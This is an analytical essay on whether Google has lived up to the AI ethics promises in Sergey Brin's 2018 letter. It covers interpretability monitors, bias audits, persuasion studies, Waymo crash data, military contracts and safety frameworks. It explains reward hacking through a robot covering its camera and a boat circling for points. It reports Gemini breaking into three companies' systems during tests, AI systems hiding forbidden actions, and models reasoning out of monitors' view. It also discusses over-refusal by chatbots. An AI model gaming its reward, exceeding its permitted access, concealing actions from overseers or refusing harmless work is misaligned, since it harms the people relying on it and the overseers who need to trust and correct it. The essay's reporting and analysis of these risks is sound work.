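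On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's team made a change similar to DeepMind's. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours work likely to improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating activations into text was going well enough for Anthropic to build monitors on it. The change was also somewhat urgent because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the written reasoning miss more. Lindsey does not consider the new tools reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

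Researchers can therefore answer Brin's question only in part. They can often tell whether a model is representing a particular thing, such as a suspicion that it is being tested. But they cannot list everything it represents, so they cannot prove that none of it is dangerous.

### Fairness

Two months before the letter, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades* (2018), which tested three commercial programs, none of them Google's, that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. On pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from Africa and Europe, the programs' highest error rate was 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and 34.7% for darker-skinned women.

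Brin asked about "measures of fairness", and mathematicians had already shown that reasonable measures can conflict. Suppose a bank uses a program to flag borrowers who will default. In group A, 50 out of 100 people will default, and in group B, 20 out of 100. In both groups, the program catches 80% of the defaulters and wrongly flags 20% of everyone else, which seems fair. But its flags are correct 80% of the time in group A (40 of 50) and only half the time in group B (16 of 32). Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved in 2016 that every program has this kind of conflict unless its predictions are perfect or the groups have the same underlying rate. Better technology does not remove the problem, so someone has to choose which measure matters most.

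Google made a poor choice of this sort in February 2024. Its Gemini chatbot produced pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from 1943 and similarly unhistorical American founding fathers, and Google stopped it from generating images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice-president, explained that Google had tuned the tool to show a range of people but failed to allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The tool had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. The following month Brin told a gathering of programmers, "We definitely messed up on the image generation", and mostly blamed a lack of thorough testing. He was probably right, since a few historical prompts would have exposed the fault.

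More recent audits have looked at hiring, where mistakes do more harm. *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (Jiafu An and colleagues, 2025) tested how five models, including Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, scored about 361,000 CVs for entry-level jobs. Randomly assigned names suggested each applicant's sex and race. The models gave women higher scores than equally qualified men and gave Black men lower ones. At a typical cut-off, the differences would change a candidate's chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points.

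But the direction of the bias depends on the set-up. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added details such as a company's name and an instruction to accept only the best candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female applicants. Telling the models to be unbiased did not reliably help, but finding and neutralising the directions in their activations that tracked race and sex cut the differences to below 2.5%. An employer could therefore test a model on bare CVs, find it fair, and still get biased results in use.

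### Manipulation

In 2018, people worried about messages tailored to each person. Sandra Matz and colleagues had reported in 2017 that Facebook advertisements matched to people's personalities led to up to 50% more purchases than mismatched ones, and the Cambridge Analytica scandal made the idea famous.

Tailoring now looks like a minor part of the problem. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. They measured each person's agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale and compared it with a control group's. Tailoring the conversation to the person added less than a point. Additional training for persuasion raised the effect by up to 51%, and the choice of instructions by up to 27%. The most effective instruction was to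 offer a lot of facts and evidence.

The most persuasive combination moved people by about 16 points on average, and by 26 points among those who initially disagreed. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. That matters for Brin's question because giving people good evidence is not manipulation, but overwhelming them with claims they have no time to check comes close to it.

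The participants were paid and had agreed to talk about politics with a chatbot, so voters who can simply leave the chat are probably harder to persuade. More than half of the effect had disappeared after a month.

Since 2025, Google DeepMind has tested its most capable models for harmful manipulation, which it tries to distinguish from ordinary persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes its experiments with about 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed public policy, money or health with a model that was sometimes instructed to use manipulative tactics, such as playing on fear. The researchers counted how often the model used these tactics and separately measured whether people changed their beliefs or actions. How often the model used the tactics did not reliably predict whether people changed, so a company cannot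 judge the danger just by searching transcripts for manipulation. Results also varied by subject and country, so a model that passes a test on health advice in Britain may still be dangerous when giving financial advice in India.

### Safety, from sentience to self-driving cars

Machine sentience was at one end of Brin's range of safety concerns, and researchers still have no agreed test for it. In 2023 a group led by Patrick Butlin and Robert Long compared AI systems with the main scientific theories of consciousness. They found no strong candidate for consciousness but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one.

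An AI system does not need to be sentient to pursue the wrong goal, as the first initiative Brin named makes clear. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) introduced *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper he wrote with Dario Amodei and four others from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They wanted to replace speculation with problems that engineers could work on.

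The basic difficulty is that designers want one thing and can only score another. Suppose a cleaning robot loses a point for every mess its camera sees. With ten messes in view, its score is −10. It can get to zero by cleaning the room, or by covering the camera. Training strengthens whatever behaviour scores best, so if the robot happens on the second method, it will learn to use it. It does not have to feel or resent anything. The paper calls this reward hacking, and uses the same robot to illustrate four other problems:

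- **Side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because going round it takes longer, and nobody mentioned vases in its instructions.
- **Limited oversight:** it should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but its owner cannot check every decision.
- **Unsafe exploration:** it experiments with new ways of mopping and puts a wet mop into an electrical socket.
- **Unfamiliar conditions:** habits that it learned in an office are dangerous in a factory.

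OpenAI saw reward hacking in a real system that same year. It trained a program to play a boat-racing game in which hitting targets earned points. The boat went in circles hitting the same targets, caught fire repeatedly and never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players. Brin mentioned conscious machines and cars but not the problems in between, such as this one, although the first item on his own list was almost entirely about them.

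Waymo has the strongest safety evidence of any system in the letter, though the 5 million test miles that Brin cited were far too few to show that its cars were safer than human drivers. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show this with 95% confidence. They based this on the American rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, average human drivers would have about a 95% chance of covering 5 million miles without a death.

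Injuries are more common than deaths, so a difference in their rate can be detected sooner. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo (2025) compared the company's crashes over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025, with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer that injured a pedestrian. By September 2025 Waymo's comparison covered 127 million miles, and the reduction in serious-injury crashes was about 90%.

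Waymo's own staff did these calculations, and the human benchmark depends on estimates of how many crashes go unreported. The cars also drove mostly in warm cities and, for much of the period, away from motorways. 127 million miles is still too few to compare death rates, because human drivers would average only one or two deaths over that distance. A good average can also hide particular faults, and in December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after its cars in Austin had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses, which is illegal and endangers children. Even so, the cars very probably injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do in the places where they operate.

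The record for language models that act on their own is worse. The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026) that Gemini had entered the systems of three real companies during tests, and Google confirmed it. Anthropic's models have done similar things, and Lindsey mentions attempts by AI systems to cover up forbidden actions. Engineers can compare Waymo's crashes per million miles with those of human drivers, but no such benchmark exists for AI agents with internet access, which can do harm in far more ways than a car can.

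## Has Google been the ethical leader the letter promised?

Google came closest to ethical leadership in 2018, when it published some of the most specific limits any large AI developer had set on its own work. It dropped the two most important limits in February 2025. In April 2026 it gave the US military access to its Gemini models for classified work, apparently on looser terms than OpenAI had accepted. Its safety practices are respectable but not the best in the field.

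A fair test is what Google promised, whether it kept those promises once doing so meant giving something up, and what its rivals did under the same pressure. This doesn't settle whether a technology company should work for the armed forces, and people who think it should can still ask whether Google kept its word.

### Project Maven and the AI Principles

Google said its software for Project Maven only flagged objects in drone video for people to review and was for "non-offensive" uses. The employees who objected feared the military would use the results to choose targets. They petitioned Google to cancel the project and adopt a policy of never building warfare technology. About 4,000 people signed the petition and at least 12 resigned, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*.

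On 1 June 2018, five weeks after Brin's letter, the head of Google Cloud responded to the protest by telling staff that Google would not renew the contract, which was worth a few million dollars. Palantir, a data analysis company, took over the work for the Pentagon, and Maven has since become a $13 billion programme.

Pichai published the AI Principles on 7 June. They set out seven general aims, such as avoiding unfair bias, and ruled out four kinds of work:

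- technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweighed the risks
- weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly help to do so
- surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms"
- technologies whose purpose conflicts with international law and human rights

The petitioners had wanted more than this. Pichai said Google would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training and search and rescue. The words "principal purpose" also left a gap for general-purpose products such as language models, which are not built mainly to injure people even if a customer later uses them to select targets.

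Still, the principles had some effect. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would comply with the principles. It also lacked some of the security certifications the contract required, so it might not have won. Even so, the withdrawal is some of the best evidence for Brin's forecast, because Google gave up a chance at the contract and cited its published principles.

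DeepMind had promised more. Its founders sold the company to Google in 2014 on the condition that its AI would never serve military purposes, according to *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026). In 2018 DeepMind signed a public pledge not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control. DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis, and Jeff Dean of Google also signed it.

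### How the weapons pledge ended

Google returned to defence work gradually. In December 2022 it won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. On 4 February 2025 it rewrote its AI Principles and removed the passages on weapons and surveillance.

Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, gave the reasons in a blog post. They described a global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security. The new principles still call for human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but they replace the outright ban on weapons with a test of whether the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. A contract to build a targeting system could pass that test, whereas the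 old principles ruled it out whatever its benefits.

Turner, a DeepMind research scientist who resigned over the 2026 agreement, reports that Hassabis later said the principles had not changed. Turner replies that a principle is a commitment made in advance, so that nobody can argue themselves out of it when the benefits look tempting. Hassabis may have meant that Google still weighs the same values, and the 2018 text did allow Google to weigh benefits against general harms. But Turner is right that the rule changed for weapons and surveillance.

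Turner also disputes the argument from democracy. Even if democratic countries need military AI, he writes, a company can supply it for some uses, such as missile defence, and refuse it for others, such as choosing human targets without human control. The Pentagon answers that commercial companies should not dictate how the armed forces use technology in wartime. This objection is serious because voters can remove a government but not Google's management. It is weaker where the law has not caught up with the technology, as with surveillance.

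### "Any lawful government purpose"

In December 2025 the Pentagon launched an internal AI platform that ran on Gemini, and in March 2026 Google extended AI agents to the Pentagon's workforce of about three million for unclassified tasks. On 27 April 2026 more than 600 Google employees, over 20 of them directors or vice-presidents, asked Pichai to refuse the next step, which was classified work.

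Their main argument was a practical one, that Google cannot tell whether users on the most secret networks are breaking its rules. These networks are "air-gapped", meaning they have no connection to the public internet, so Google cannot see what users ask Gemini or what they do with the answers.

Google signed the agreement at 4 p.m. that same day, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The signing came exactly eight years after Brin's letter.

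The agreement lets the Pentagon use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose", and a Pentagon official confirmed the "lawful use" wording to the press. The other terms come from a report by The Information. Reuters could not verify that report, according to The Jerusalem Post. The reported terms say the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". They also give Google no right to veto lawful government decisions and require it to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks.

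Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports that lawyers found little in this that would bind the Pentagon because, in their view, "should not" creates no enforceable duty. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI read the contract as requiring Google to remove a technical safeguard if it blocks something lawful the government wants to do.

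"Lawful" also allows more than it may seem to. US law restricts the government's power to search people or intercept their messages, but agencies can buy commercial data from brokers. A phone's location history reveals little until someone combines it with purchases, contacts and addresses. AI can do this for millions of people, and legal experts told Nolan that this is, in practice, mass surveillance and is currently legal.

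Google defended the agreement as responsible in a statement to the Washington Examiner (*Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, 2026). It said that it supports government work in areas such as logistics, cybersecurity, translation and fleet maintenance, that the agreement provides access to its commercial models on standard terms, and that it remains committed to the consensus against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without proper human oversight. Google may intend this, but it has little means of checking that the Pentagon does too.

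Google still turns down some work. Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* reports that Google left a $100 million drone-swarm programme. The official reason was a lack of resources, but internal records seen by Bloomberg showed that the withdrawal followed an ethics review. Such a review can stop a project that is plainly about weapons, but it can't do much about a general-purpose model whose later uses are secret.

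Turner had proposed a compromise before the deal. His 25-page plan combined contract limits with an internal review body under the chief scientist. The sales side would get two of the seven seats, and the body could delay a contract by no more than ten days. If management overruled the body, the AI staff would learn of it in a yearly report. Hassabis referred the plan to senior policy staff, but Turner never received an assessment. The Pentagon would probably have rejected the contract limits, but Google could have set up the review body without its consent.

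Staff have less influence than in 2018. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google has since closed many internal mailing lists and that layoffs have weakened workers' bargaining position. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the engineer Sofia Liguori resigned in October 2026 over Google's contracts with the US and Israeli militaries. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher, left the same month over similar concerns. In reply, Google told the BBC that it reviews all such contracts against its AI Principles and forbids retaliation against employees who raise concerns, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

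### What rivals did under the same pressure

The Pentagon made the same demand of the other leading developers. OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI both accepted "all lawful use". But OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), while Google agreed to adjust its own on request. Bullock thought OpenAI's contract also gave some guarantee against certain kinds of domestic surveillance, which Google's lacks. He warned that OpenAI had published only part of its contract and that other clauses might undo the guarantee.

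Anthropic refused to let its Claude models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, though it was willing to work for the military and already had a Pentagon contract. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk, a label previously reserved for foreign companies. Anthropic says the label has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

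The punishment consists of two designations made under different laws, and the courts have disagreed about them. In August a judge in San Francisco struck down one as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, accepting that a heavily restricted model might fail during a military operation. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear that case, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

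So Google had good reason to fear the consequences of refusing. It also had more government business at stake than Anthropic and was fighting antitrust cases brought by the same government. Yet Anthropic kept its two limits at great expense, while Google had removed its own more than a year before the Pentagon's ultimatum. Unlike Microsoft, Google did not file a court brief supporting Anthropic, although Dean signed one in a personal capacity. He left Google in August 2026 and has not publicly linked his departure to the agreement.

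### The initiatives Brin named

Apart from the blog post on safety research, the initiatives in the letter were organisations, and their records are mixed.

DeepMind Ethics & Society began in October 2017 with its own researchers and a panel of outside fellows. DeepMind's researchers published substantial work on ethics, including a 2021 classification of the risks of language models by Laura Weidinger and colleagues that other researchers have used widely, but the unit gave outsiders no power over the company's decisions. Manyika, one of its first fellows, later joined Google and co-wrote the post announcing the 2025 principles.

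PAIR, the programme on people and AI, has the best practical record of the three. In 2018 it released the What-If Tool, which lets developers change details of a case and see whether a model's answer changes. For instance, a bank could alter an applicant's age and check whether the model still approves the loan. PAIR published a design guidebook in 2019 and released a tool in 2024 for comparing the answers of two language models.

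The Partnership on AI began as a group of technology companies and now includes charities and universities. In 2023 it published guidance on releasing large models safely. But it cannot force its members to do anything. The digital rights group Access Now resigned in 2020 because it had seen no sign that the partnership changed how its corporate members behaved.

In March 2019 Google announced an outside council of eight members to advise it on AI ethics. It wanted a range of views, and the members included Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. More than 2,000 employees objected to her views on transgender rights and immigration, and Google dissolved the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it.

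A more damaging dispute followed in December 2020 over Timnit Gebru, co-author of *Gender Shades* and co-leader of Google's Ethical AI team. She and colleagues had written a paper on the dangers of large language models, including their energy use and the biases they absorb from their training text. Google asked her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. Gebru set conditions for staying and said that if Google didn't meet them, she would agree on a date to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately.

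Gebru says Google fired her. Dean, who then led Google's AI research, said she had resigned. He also said the paper ignored recent work on reducing bias and energy use, and was submitted without enough time for internal review. Pichai later apologised that the episode had led some employees to question their place at Google. Whichever account of her departure is right, Google had asked its own ethics researchers to withdraw criticism of a technology it was developing.

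### Safety commitments

Google's main promise on severe risks is the Frontier Safety Framework, which Google DeepMind first published in May 2024. It defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could do serious harm without extra protection, such as by giving substantial help with a cyberattack. Google tests its models for early signs of approaching these levels. If a model reaches one, the framework calls for stronger security and tighter limits on the model's release. Google was following Anthropic and OpenAI, which had published similar policies in 2023, though later versions of the framework also covered harmful manipulation and the risk that a model might resist human control.

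Google has drawn more criticism for how it reports its results. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and soon offered it free to the public, but did not publish the first safety document until about three weeks after the release. In August, Fortune reported that British lawmakers had accused Google DeepMind of a "breach of trust". They argued that it had broken the transparency commitments it made at an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024.

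Google said that it was keeping those commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked the model. It had earlier said that the first release was "experimental" and that full documentation would come with general availability. The Seoul commitments set no deadline, so whether Google broke them is debatable. But people can misuse an experimental model as easily as a finished one. Google's later technical report showed that this model had reached an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks, though not the critical level.

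OpenAI has also been late. It launched its Deep Research tool in February 2025, about three weeks before publishing the tool's safety report. Google improved with Gemini 3 that November, when it published a separate report on the framework's tests in the same month it released the model.

The Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns for stricter control of AI, has a panel of experts grade AI developers. In December 2025 the panel gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and xAI a D. The institute's own position may influence the grades, and a single grade leaves out a lot, but the ranking fits the other evidence that Google was one of the more careful developers, though not the most careful.

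### Brin's call for speed

Brin returned to daily work at Google after ChatGPT appeared. In late February 2025, three weeks after Google dropped the weapons pledge, he sent a memo to the staff working on Gemini. The New York Times and other outlets published parts of it. "The final race to A.G.I. is afoot," he wrote, referring to artificial general intelligence, AI that matches human ability across most mental tasks. He recommended working 60 hours a week and being in the office at least every weekday. He also complained that Google "can't keep building nanny products" and that its products had too many filters and refusals.

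This is hard to reconcile with the letter. In 2018 Brin told shareholders that Google must develop its products with ever more care, but in 2025 he told engineers that caution was holding them back. Talk of a final race also encourages people to treat every delay as a loss, including delays for safety tests.

But a filter that refuses a harmless question does not make anyone safer. Google had admitted, after the trouble with Gemini's pictures, that the tool had become too cautious. Brin was writing to his engineers about productivity and competition, and in the published passages he did not tell them to skip tests for dangerous capabilities. A company can remove pointless refusals and still test rigorously whether its models would help with cyberattacks.

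The complaint about nanny products is therefore compatible with the letter. The race is harder to reconcile with the letter, because Brin also expected AGI to arrive once AI began to improve itself. Anyone who believes that has more reason to be careful than Brin had in 2018, when his examples were photo recognition and short email replies.
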